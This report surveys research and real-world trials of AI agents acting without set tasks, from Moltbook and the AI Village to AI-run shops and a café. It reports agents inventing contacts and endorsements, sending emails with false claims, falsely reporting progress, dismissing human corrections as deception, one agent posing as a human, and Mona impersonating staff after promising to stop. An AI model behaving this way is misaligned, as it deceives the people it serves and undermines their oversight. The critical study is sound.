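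The agents produced some recognisable pictures, but they also published dozens of near-copies, including many fox-like and fishbone-like shapes. People and agents both arrived at a car. People started from a face and went by way of an eye and a frog, while the agents went from an abstract bird to a car seat, then a dashboard, then a bonnet ornament.

Much of the repetition arose because the agents kept breeding from the same parents. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the agents' selections with random ones, the pictures became more varied but were still closely related. Memory had mixed effects. An agent that could see none of its earlier steps published duplicates, and one that could see the previous step did better. But when agents could see ten steps, several runs filled up with pictures of soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that a longer record reinforces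 whatever the agent has already decided to make. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) adds that agents often notice interesting patterns but get stuck on them, whereas people are better at pursuing a lucky accident and then making a larger leap. The company says it does not fully understand why.

Giving the agents up to 1,000 different personalities, such as one searching for the red of terracotta clay, raised the variety of their subjects to the human level on the researchers' scale. But 10–20% of the pictures in those archives were noisy grey patterns, which score very highly on that scale, so the scale is another proxy for variety. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and focused more narrowly on perfecting its pictures.

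### Two Claude models in conversation

Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without a set topic in 200 conversations of 30 turns. It described the results in its 2025 system card for Claude 4, the report on tests that a developer publishes with a model. The copies tended to move from greetings to the question of whether they were conscious, then to expressions of gratitude, and then to spiritual language and emoji. One transcript contains 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend towards, and noted that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

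The drift's frequency depends on what one counts. *Primers • Claude 4*, a summary of the card, reports drift in 90–100% of the open-ended conversations. That figure probably fits talk of consciousness better than the spiritual stage, because Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes a passage from the card about conversations that covered the same philosophy but ended naturally before any spiritual turn. The conversations' fixed length probably contributed to the drift too, since Claude ended its conversations with itself at turn 7 on average when Anthropic allowed it to.

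The more relevant result for organisations is that the model reached the same state within 50 turns in 13% of Anthropic's automated tests, even though it had a task or a role. Anthropic's shop agents also fell into similar talk at night, although they had a business to run.

By 2026 the most common subjects had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview repeats the exercise with seven models. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary, the most common topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%) and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (about 50%). The newer models still settled on one abstract subject about half the time. These counts cover only the main topic of each conversation, so the conversations may also contain spiritual passages.

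### Agents surrounded by unfinished work

None of these settings contained work that anyone needed doing. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four that did, using invented but realistic records: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a waterway monitoring programme. Each setting included unfinished work, such as a review awaiting a decision or a gap in the data, which the agent had the authority to deal with. The researchers could check the result against the records. They ran ten models, mostly small or old, 1,800 times with open prompts such as "Do what you want."

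The agents opened the records in 97% of runs, but in 80% they wrote no file before reaching the 50-turn limit or the time limit. In 9% they wrote something that matched the records, in 1% something that contradicted them, and in 6% only boilerplate. In the rest, they stopped after reading. Overall, the agents wrote a file or chose a task for themselves in 19% of runs, compared with 16% in an empty folder, so having real work available made little difference.

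Explicitly asking the agents to summarise the files raised the figure to 86%. However, the agents read the records in only half of those runs, and many summarised files they had not opened.

Another prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," is like something a busy manager might write. Nine of the models mentioned a piece of unfinished business in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced an older Claude in this part of the study, worked on one in 87% of its runs. In 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

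Sonnet 4.5's result is the strongest evidence here that agents can find an aim for themselves. But the folders included procedures and the positions of the people involved, so the agent had access to human aims as well as facts and did not have to invent a purpose for the hospital.

Agents also overlook useful things when they have a task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), one agent listed a command called "solution" among the available tools but did not investigate it. In a separate set of command-line tasks, the researchers wrote a complete solution into the prompt, and agents used it and passed 76% of the tasks.

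Kozachek and Srivastava's agents could not ask anyone a question. In 32% of the open-ended runs, the model wrote that it needed an instruction, which an employee could have obtained by asking a colleague. The folders also never changed, so an agent that works well in response to a customer's message or a changed deadline would appear idle in this setup.

### Thirty hours on an island

The best evidence that agents will find things to do without a set task comes from *Is this machine playing?* (2026), in which Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The program reset it every hour, but the agents kept their notes. The agents built towers, climbed, bowled with the rock and tested how far they could throw things. Their behaviour varied a good deal. One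 spent most of its time laying out patterns such as a butterfly and a sailboat, and never went onto a raised platform. Some rested, answering each automatic prompt to continue with a single full stop.

Afterwards the researchers set four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. The experienced agents generally beat agents that were new to the island. When the researchers deleted the notes about one technique, performance fell on the task that needed it, so the benefit came from what the agents had written down. Deleting a false belief from the notes improved performance. Some agents also found an effective technique that the island's designers did not know was possible.

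So activity without a task can teach agents things that are useful later. But the tests took place in the same world and compared the agents with beginners, so they do not show that free play teaches more than 30 hours of practice at a set goal would.

Other researchers hope for more from societies of agents. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes a framework for groups driven by curiosity instead of goals, but does not test it. In the simulation *TerraLingua* (2026), agents without a set objective developed cooperative norms, divided labour and built on texts that earlier agents had left. But they needed energy to survive and had limited lifespans, so the designers had in effect given them something to work for.

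### Useless, or merely unrequested

The wording of the prompts may partly explain why some agents were busy and others idle. Cloos and colleagues gave their main group a file that described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, so they had partly requested the behaviour that followed. Many of Kozachek and Srivastava's agents were told only that they had no assigned task. The models also differed, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. Kozachek and Srivastava found that the rates for individual models changed with the wording and between repeated runs.

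The claim that agents without a goal do nothing useful is false if taken literally, because a minority of runs produced accurate documents about real-looking work, and the island agents acquired skills. But most of the evidence covers what agents did, with hardly any on whether anyone wanted the results. Kozachek and Srivastava came closest to measuring this by asking seven specialists to rate a sample of runs. The specialists scored most of the written files low in substance, although they agreed with one another only moderately.

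Work that nobody requested can still be valuable. The shop owner didn't ask the refund agent to look for the badly packed kettle but would be glad to hear about it. Ou's to-do app, by contrast, was competent and practical, but nobody needed another one.

People also have to spend time reading output they didn't request. When Kozachek and Srivastava's university chose a model to advise on admissions, it treated files that contradicted the records as failures and boilerplate as a drawback. It chose Mistral Small, one of the least productive models in the test, which wrote few files and, when given no task, replied that it needed an instruction. That was a reasonable choice for admissions, where an applicant may act on a wrong answer. A laboratory looking for new ideas might prefer a model that produces more, if its staff have time to discard most of them.

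## Agent communities observed online: Moltbook and the AI Village

Laboratory runs in which agents have no task are short, and researchers choose the environment. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, offers the largest record of agents acting without a shared task. It works like Reddit, with topic communities, posts, comments and votes, but people can only read it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) put its size at about 2.6 million agents in February. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) counted only about 121,000 that published a post in the first 40 days.

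### How agents join, and what their owners control

Agents usually come to Moltbook through OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. The owner can add "skills", text files that explain how to do something, including one for Moltbook. OpenClaw also has a scheduler, called the heartbeat, that makes the agent work through a checklist every 30 minutes. Once the owner installs the Moltbook skill, the agent adds the site to its checklist. At each heartbeat it downloads instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, which typically means reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. To open an account, the agent sends one request to the server, and the owner confirms it by email and with a post on X.

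The owner decides whether the agent joins, which model it runs on and what its standing instructions are, while Moltbook's operators write the checklist. Neither has to give the agent a reason for posting, and the site pays nothing. The instructions do tell agents that "communities need participation to thrive" and to "be the friend who shows up". These agents have slightly more direction than an agent with no task, because someone has told them to take part, though not what taking part should achieve.

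Owners seem to have done little to shape what their agents wrote. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared owners' X profiles with their agents' profiles and found almost no overlap in vocabulary. Owners described themselves with words such as "founder" and "crypto", while agents used words such as "helpful". However, an X profile reveals little about the private instructions an owner gives an agent, and 71% of the owners had neither a profile picture nor a description.

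### Posts without conversation

*Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, covers Moltbook's first nine days, during which it grew from 149 agents to 27,269. The agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Within five days they had produced forms of government, economies and a religion called Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a lobster god.

The agents conversed very little, though. Of the comments, 88.8% answered a post rather than another comment. No thread went deeper than four levels, and 55.1% of posts received no comments. About half the comments were copies of a template. Nearly half the communities went silent within an hour. Only 4.1% of the links between agents were reciprocal, meaning that each had responded to the other.

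Data from a longer period show a similar pattern. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found reciprocity of 3.3%, compared with 30–60% in studies of human online communities. In threads that attracted comments, 91.4% of the original authors never commented themselves. The travel and chess communities discussed other subjects, with no posts about travel or chess.

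*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found higher reciprocity, about 20%, in the first three and a half days, when only about 6,000 agents were active. Even then, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of others.

To test whether agents learned from reading one another, Li, Li and Zhou converted each post into numbers that represent its meaning, then tracked how each agent's posts changed over time. Agents did not shift towards the kinds of post that had got a good response, and did not adapt to the agents they had dealt with. No agent kept its influence for long. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that how an agent's posts change seems to depend on its model or its initial prompt.

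That result may have more to do with memory than with societies of agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no lasting memory between sessions, whereas Li, Li and Zhou list memory among the features that set the site apart. If most agents start each heartbeat afresh, they can't be expected to learn. In TerraLingua, simulated agents could read their predecessors' texts and did build on them.

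### What the checklist explains

Agents' behaviour on Moltbook closely followed the site's instructions. Using 41 archived copies of the instruction files, Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes during the 40 days they studied and compared activity before and after each one. On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments on their first day, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, the operators rewrote the checklist to include the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616.

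The March comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only four days after the change. Posts had also jumped from about 12,000 a day to 32,000 in the last week of February, after the operators introduced a puzzle for checking new posts and relaxed the rules on following other agents. Part of the fall in March may be the end of that surge.

Some of the conversation was missing because, until March, the checklist had no step for answering replies to one's own posts, so agents rarely did it. The new checklist made this the top priority, yet agents took part in 12.7% of the threads they had started afterwards, compared with 13.1% before. Either four days was too short for the change to show, or the models themselves tend not to return to their threads. An early file's recommendation to vote for good posts also had little effect, and when voting for comments became an explicit step, the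 share of comments with a vote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

Not everything on Moltbook came from agents acting on their own. People cannot post through the website, but an owner can tell an agent exactly what to write. Some accounts were probably not language models. The busiest long-lived account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which suggests it was a script. Automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens made up 64% of posts in the largest community, or about 40% of all posts on the site. Somebody presumably hoped to profit from those tokens, so this spam more likely reflects owners' goals than a lack of goals among agents.

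Social networks also encourage chatter, and plenty of human posts go unread too. Moltbook has no product to finish or customer to satisfy, so it is poor evidence of what an undirected agent would do inside a company, but better evidence of how standing instructions affect agents. An agent that has to consider contributing every half hour will contribute whether or not it has anything to add, so a manager who schedules an agent to report hourly can expect many empty reports. The simplest remedy may be to tell the agent that it need not report when it has nothing to add.

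Empty posts can also do damage. Zerhoudi and colleagues found passwords and access keys in posts. Zhang and colleagues found that posts attacking or manipulating other agents scored six times as high as ordinary ones. Only 7.5% of the responses to these posts were defensive, while 17% treated the posts as philosophy.

### The AI Village

AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI can do, has run the AI Village since April 2025 and sets goals for its agents. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has its own computer, an internet connection, email and a group chat with the others. Staff usually post a new open-ended goal on Monday, such as organising an event, and send one to four more messages during the week. After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write notes for later, which carry over to the next goal. The Village began with four agents working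 two hours a day. By the time Kozobarich observed it as an outsider in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had 27 agents working eight hours a day.

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, written for AI Digest, reviews the results of 16 goals that staff set for 19 models between April and December 2025. For the first goal, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity. Viewers could join the chat, where they helped stuck agents, sent them on odd errands and sometimes tricked them. The agents then wrote an interactive story and gathered 23 people in a San Francisco park to perform it. While planning that event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents agreed that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it.

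After staff closed the chat to viewers, the agents made $200 from merchandise, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week. The agents also recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed. But they needed 126 responses and had never set up the conditions they wanted to compare, according to AI Digest, whose online timeline consists of summaries written by AI models.

Staff asked the agents only to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built a web page that checks which benefits a person can claim, then decided on their own to send about 300 emails promoting the page and a game. Most of the emails contained invented claims, and most went to addresses that did not exist. Kozobarich traces one claim to a polite and probably automated rejection from the charity Heifer International. The agents recorded the rejection as evidence that Heifer found the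 tool useful, and noted the supposed endorsement as something to include in all later messages. By the end, they were telling others that Heifer used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

Models released later in 2025 kept to their goals better. o3 had repeatedly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, but Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not. When the goal was to build a digital museum, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 18 exhibits and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed eight. Even the newer agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. The comparison uses only one copy of each model, with its own accumulated notes, so Tekofsky presents the Village's results as proof that a behaviour can occur, not as a measure of how often it does. In a few trials, a single agent did about as well as the whole Village on the same goal.

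Kozobarich thinks the agents' main difficulty with open-ended goals was knowing when they had finished. When staff once let them ask people to carry out tasks in the physical world, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the agents had expanded it to include buried time capsules around the world, environmental sensors, codes at every location and a dashboard. Each addition made sense given the one before, but together they made the project impossible. Agents also stopped too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once gave up 80 minutes before the end of the day, after promising several times to make progress. Staff eventually added automatic reminders for idle agents.

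### The 2026 fundraiser

AI Digest repeated the charity goal in spring 2026 with much stronger models. The agents raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Group chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
| Contacting strangers | Direct outreach | Rules against it |
| Where agents promoted the appeal | Mostly Twitter | Mostly sites for other agents |

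The organisers attribute the smaller total to the audience more than to the agents. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, says that people watching the agents gave most of the money in 2025, and that fewer were excited to follow the second attempt. She thinks this was because viewers could no longer join the chat, and because a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty now that many people use agents at work. She says the agents' work was more impressive than before, and included several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

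Much of their other activity had little chance of raising money. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's own history, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being assigned new tasks. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a blogging site for agents with 37 writers, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Comment counts are at best an indirect measure of promotion, and these comments did not reach potential donors, since the readers were other agents.

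Kozobarich offers a second explanation. The agents worried that people would not trust an appeal run by AI, so they concentrated on proving that the donation links were genuine and adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians." They spent more effort on this than on reaching donors. They also had fewer ways to reach donors, because AI Digest had restricted unsolicited messages after the false emails of 2025 and the agents were reluctant to open social media accounts.

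The two fundraisers cannot show how much human direction helped, because people in the 2025 chat both advised the agents and donated. Closing the chat removed their advice and much of their reason to give. To separate the two effects, AI Digest would need to run similar agents side by side and let viewers talk to one group but only watch the other. The fall from $1,984 to $510 shows that better models did not make up for a smaller audience and tighter rules.

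### Busywork in the newest results

In some weeks, staff let the agents choose their own goals. During one of these weeks, in late May 2026, eight agents drew largely on their own notes to write a 10,362-word paper about whether text can preserve an experience. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 75 short pieces in seven minutes while a search service was down. Both examples come from AI Digest's summary of the week, which an AI model wrote. The models had changed since 2025, but their interest in themselves resembled that of several agents in the laboratory runs.

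Goals set by staff also led to more output than anyone could use. In April, agents asked to build interactive worlds made impressive ones, including an ocean harbour with submarines. Many then competed to make theirs larger and generated thousands of pages, more than a visitor could explore, according to AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026). In June, the Village held a three-hour event in San Francisco that drew 15 people. AI Digest records that other agents made 253 web pages documenting it.

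The strongest models sometimes did too little instead. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* describes a goal from the same period that required agents to fine-tune a leader for themselves, by training an existing model further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 began with a model too small to use the Village's software and wrote or collected 35 examples, where hundreds or thousands are normal. In 2025, by contrast, agents had planned an experiment with 90 conditions that they could not run. The new leader eventually chose a project, a dashboard of the Village's own messages and activity, and the others worked on it for 20 hours. The dashboard worked, although it listed a member of staff as one of the AI models.

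The latest long experiment began on 6 July 2026, when staff gave each of 22 agents a different goal. AI Digest reports that Claude Fable 5 sold its first piece of merchandise within 90 minutes and that a subscriber shared Claude Opus 4.5's newsletter within four hours. Most setbacks in the second week were practical. Missing logins blocked posts, emails to researchers ended up in quarantine, and GPT-5.2 lost a day to YouTube's publishing tools.

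Newer models still produce busywork, although its form has changed. Agents now forget their goals and invent resources less often, but they still make large quantities of material that nobody requested. For another 2026 goal, AI Digest reports that the agents made real progress on software tools and got perfect scores in four old text adventure games, but also congratulated themselves and gave inconsistent statistics about their work. Most of this evidence comes from summaries written by AI models, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes. Nobody has measured how the share of busywork changes from one generation of models to the next.

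Silence is also easily mistaken for idleness. AI Digest notes that Claude Fable 5 posted nothing during a goal in June despite two reminders. A US export-control order had made the model unavailable for the San Francisco event that month, and may explain this silence too.

Brief guidance from staff sometimes made an unproductive week productive. When agents chose their own goals in December 2025, they spent the first part of the week documenting supposed computer bugs. A staff member then told them that most of these were their own mistakes, and they built several dashboards and a system for managing their notes, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025). The fine-tuning project recovered after staff told the agents to start from the most capable model available.

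Human correction did not always work. During a week of debates in September 2025, staff repeatedly told the agents to return to debating, but the agents kept listing bugs, 48% of which nobody could reproduce. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day searching for a document that had never existed. When people told them it did not exist, the agents treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them, and one later recorded the episode as a formative moment in the Village's history.

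Agents sometimes corrected one another. In June 2026, Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, proposed publishing Spanish, French and Hindi translations to reach 2.4 billion people. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the files still contained the English text with a language label in front. It objected that publishing them could mislead someone in an emergency, and the agents did not publish them.

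## Shops, cafés and start-ups run by AI agents

Since 2025, AI agents have run several real businesses with the open-ended goal of making a profit. Customers either buy or leave, so a shop is a harder test than Moltbook, where nobody pays for a post, or the AI Village, where staff usually change the goal every week. Most of the business trials come from Andon Labs, the start-up that wants to take humans out of the loop.

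Telling an agent to make a profit gives it a measurable goal but leaves open how long the business may lose money first and how much it should spend on keeping customers happy. The agent can also cut this month's loss by ordering no stock.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs to find out whether a model could work for days or weeks without human help, and whether results from Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, carried over to a real one. In the first phase, the results did not carry over well. Claudius lost money, told people it was a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

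By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. When an agent asked, people restocked the machines or helped with orders, and charged a fee.

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it better tools. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering. It could browse suppliers' websites but could not pay them, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared.

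Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared Slack channel. In one message, Cash announced a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, banned margins under 50% and required its own approval for every financial decision. With $2,649.20 already earned, the shop still needed $12,350.80, but Cash miscalculated the gap as $12,287.25.

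After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but Cash gave money away in other ways. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. If the shop buys a cube for $40 and sells it for $60, a 10% discount cuts the profit from $20 to $14, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the cube leaves the shop with a $40 loss. Anthropic wanted to stop unnecessary generosity, and discounts were only a proxy for that. It suspects that the shop began to make money despite Cash, its chief executive.

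On some mornings, staff found that Claudius and Cash had been chatting all night, in messages that ended up celebrating "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, the agents gave its length as nearly 13 hours and listed 27 notes about the journey among their achievements. Copies of Claude drift into similar talk when they have no set topic. These two had a profit target, but there was little they could do at night to meet it, and each message prompted another. More forceful instructions eventually stopped this.

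Anthropic gives more credit to a change in procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius used to offer a low price and an optimistic delivery date immediately. Staff instructed it to look both up first. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which keeps employees from repeating common mistakes.

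Looking things up helped Claudius more than having Cash as its boss did, because Cash ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots. These included an eagerness to please, which Anthropic traces to the models' training to be helpful. A second agent with the same leanings will usually approve what the first one proposes, whereas looking up a supplier's price adds a fact that was not in the conversation. Staff also gave direction through this procedure, because they had decided that an accurate quote was worth a slower sale.

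Anthropic made these changes while it was also upgrading the models and while customers, who were its own employees, were growing tired of haggling. Its view that procedures mattered more is therefore the informed opinion of the people who ran the shop, without a controlled comparison to support it. They also rate a third agent, Clothius, above the chief executive. Clothius made only custom merchandise, and this clear division of labour left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

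People still had to step in when customers led the agents into mistakes. Cash and Claudius were ready to fix a price in advance for 400 pounds of onions until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but when someone reported shoplifting, it offered them a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and staff had to give the position back to Cash.

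In each case people corrected a fact or enforced an existing rule, without changing the shop's purpose. The refunds raise a different question, because refunding an unhappy colleague gives up margin for goodwill. The agents were told to make a profit but not how much goodwill was worth, and they decided this according to their training.

### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate card. The goal was to turn a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours. It also found decorators online, instructed them by phone, and hired two full-time employees.

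Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. An early Bloomberg report, retold in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, put the loss at about $13,000 and gave Luna's estimate that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, the estimate looks low, because rent is $250 a day and the other $250 would have to cover employees' pay and stock. Five months after opening, the shop was still losing money, according to technews's *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026), a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs announcement.

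The stock was part of the problem. A New York Times reporter who visited in April found an empty front window, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles (*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, reprinted in The Star, 2026). Luna also scheduled too few people for the busy weekend hours, and changed the rota after discussing it with the team.

The best-documented human intervention concerns an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI store manager, had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the contract. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go,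 and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

People chose when to raise the matter, framed the question and made the final decision to dismiss the employee, although headlines credited the AI. An agent gets a strong hint about the answer if it is asked whether an employee is still a good fit just after retrieving the rule the employee broke. Memory was not Luna's only weakness, because it knew about the lateness while it was issuing warnings and could have asked then what to do next. A profit target alone does not settle how often a shop should forgive lateness, because the shop has to weigh patience with one person against reliability for everyone else.

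People also set limits before the shop opened. Andon Labs employs both workers and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. When Luna cancels a shift, people handle the pay. In *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website, Luna separates the decisions it makes alone from those it refers to a "Board". It also told Sherwood News that it has advisers at Andon Labs. An agent's description of how it works is weak evidence, but Luna's fits what happened over the dismissal.

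On other matters, Luna set the policy by default. It did not always tell job applicants that they were talking to an AI. When one applicant remarked that its camera was off, it replied that it had no face. Employers can reasonably disagree about when to disclose this, but an owner should set this kind of limit before interviews begin.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by an agent called Mona that used Google's Gemini. According to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, Mona's short instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for any tools it needed. Mona arranged food permits and suppliers, advertised for staff and hired two baristas.

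Some early mistakes came from working around BankID, a digital identity that many Swedish services require and Mona did not have. Mona favoured suppliers that did not ask for it. According to tportal's Croatian article *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, Mona signed a three-year electricity contract for this reason, without comparing prices. People had to handle company registration and tax filings, which required BankID.

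More seriously, Mona emailed officials about an alcohol licence under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that a real person would carry more weight. When staff objected, it promised to stop, but soon sent another message under a different colleague's name. To prevent this, the agent needed a firm rule against impersonation, and ideally an email account that made it impossible, rather than a better business plan.

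Mona was also bad at ordering supplies. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others none arrived. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames its memory, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Mona has no record of an old order once it drops out of that window.

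Forgetting does not explain all of Mona's mistakes. In the first week of stocking up, it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, it also bought 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the sandwiches. Andon Labs describes both cases in its own post, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The egg order suggests that Mona didn't know enough about the kitchen. The tomato order suggests poor judgement, since tinned tomatoes last longer but do not belong in a fresh sandwich.

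Less than a month after opening, the café had taken about $5,700 in sales and had under $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the spending went on one-off set-up costs, so these figures were weak evidence of whether the café could support itself. By November, set-up costs were a weaker explanation for the poor results. The café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the fees for running Mona's model matched or exceeded sales, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

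By then Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI. A visitor looking for a cinnamon bun in November found the display cabinet empty, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report. Mona had stopped ordering any fresh food over the summer because pastries were going to waste, which left only a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Rubel Ali, a barista, said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and walked out.

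Mona had replaced profit with a proxy, the amount of food thrown away. Suppose the café buys 20 buns at $1 each and sells 14 at $4. It throws away $6 worth of buns and still makes $36. If it orders none, it wastes nothing but earns nothing from buns, and it loses the coffee sales that would have come with them. The same reasoning led to the tinned tomatoes.

The new model may not have caused the empty cabinet. The decision dates from the summer, and Andon Labs switched models to prepare for the winter, so the policy may already have been in place. In that case, the new model kept a policy that was driving customers away, which is a smaller fault than introducing one. Either way, switching to a stronger model did not fix the business by itself. The baristas knew why people were leaving. The café had a wall telephone for leaving Mona comments, but it kept repeating the opening hours.

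The Ukrainian restaurateur Artem Yatsenko, quoted in InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), thinks clearer instructions would have helped. He argues that the owners told the AI to run a café without giving it proper limits, and that the AI itself was not stupid. A rule that the cabinet must never be empty at lunchtime would have saved some sales. But owners rarely think to write that down, and a human manager would not need to be told that eggs require a stove. An owner who has to anticipate every such gap saves little time by using an agent.

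### Start-ups

A shop's owner chooses what kind of business it is, but Andon Labs has also let agents make that choice. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from three developers think up business ideas, such as same-day printing of funeral programmes, and compete to earn the most real-world profit. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses listed were losing money.

| Developer of the model | Businesses | Sales | Combined loss | Smallest and largest loss |
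|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 11 | $1,013 | $95 and $503 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 0 | $447 | $18 and $254 |
| Google | 5 | 1 | $1,282 | $130 and $311 |

OpenAI's models rank highest on profit, although they have sold nothing. Every business on the list has lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them all. The Anthropic models look more promising to anyone who thinks early customers are worth paying for, but that judgement depends on how long they are willing to wait for a return, which the profit figure doesn't measure. Many new businesses lose money at first, so these results don't show that the ideas are bad.

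In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, with AI agents, and he described the results in *Wired*. The agents told him they had made progress on the product when they had not. When he joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it, although nobody had asked them to. The invented reports are the more serious problem, because an owner can ignore chatter about an outing but may base the next decision on a false report that testing is complete.

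### The businesses that make money

The vending machines are the clearest success. Technews reports that, according to Andon Labs, the best models could run them at a profit by the end of 2025. But they are much easier to run than a shop, because they stand in offices full of potential customers and need no sales assistants. Andon Labs blames high rent and wages for part of the losses at the shop and the café.

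People also made many of the important decisions for the profitable machines. At Anthropic, they decided where the machines stood, which models and tools the agents had, when an agent had to check a price, and whether each purchase went ahead. They delivered the goods and sorted out the trouble customers caused. The agents handled product research, pricing and most conversations with customers. The machines are good evidence that agents can make money inside a business that people have designed, but not that they can do so without people.

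Other firms make larger claims. According to Y Combinator's *Light Anchor*, the company says its agents run a flagship consumer brand and several experimental stores, and it wants thousands of businesses to run with little or no human intervention. This is the company's own description, and agents could run a brand's operations without making a profit.

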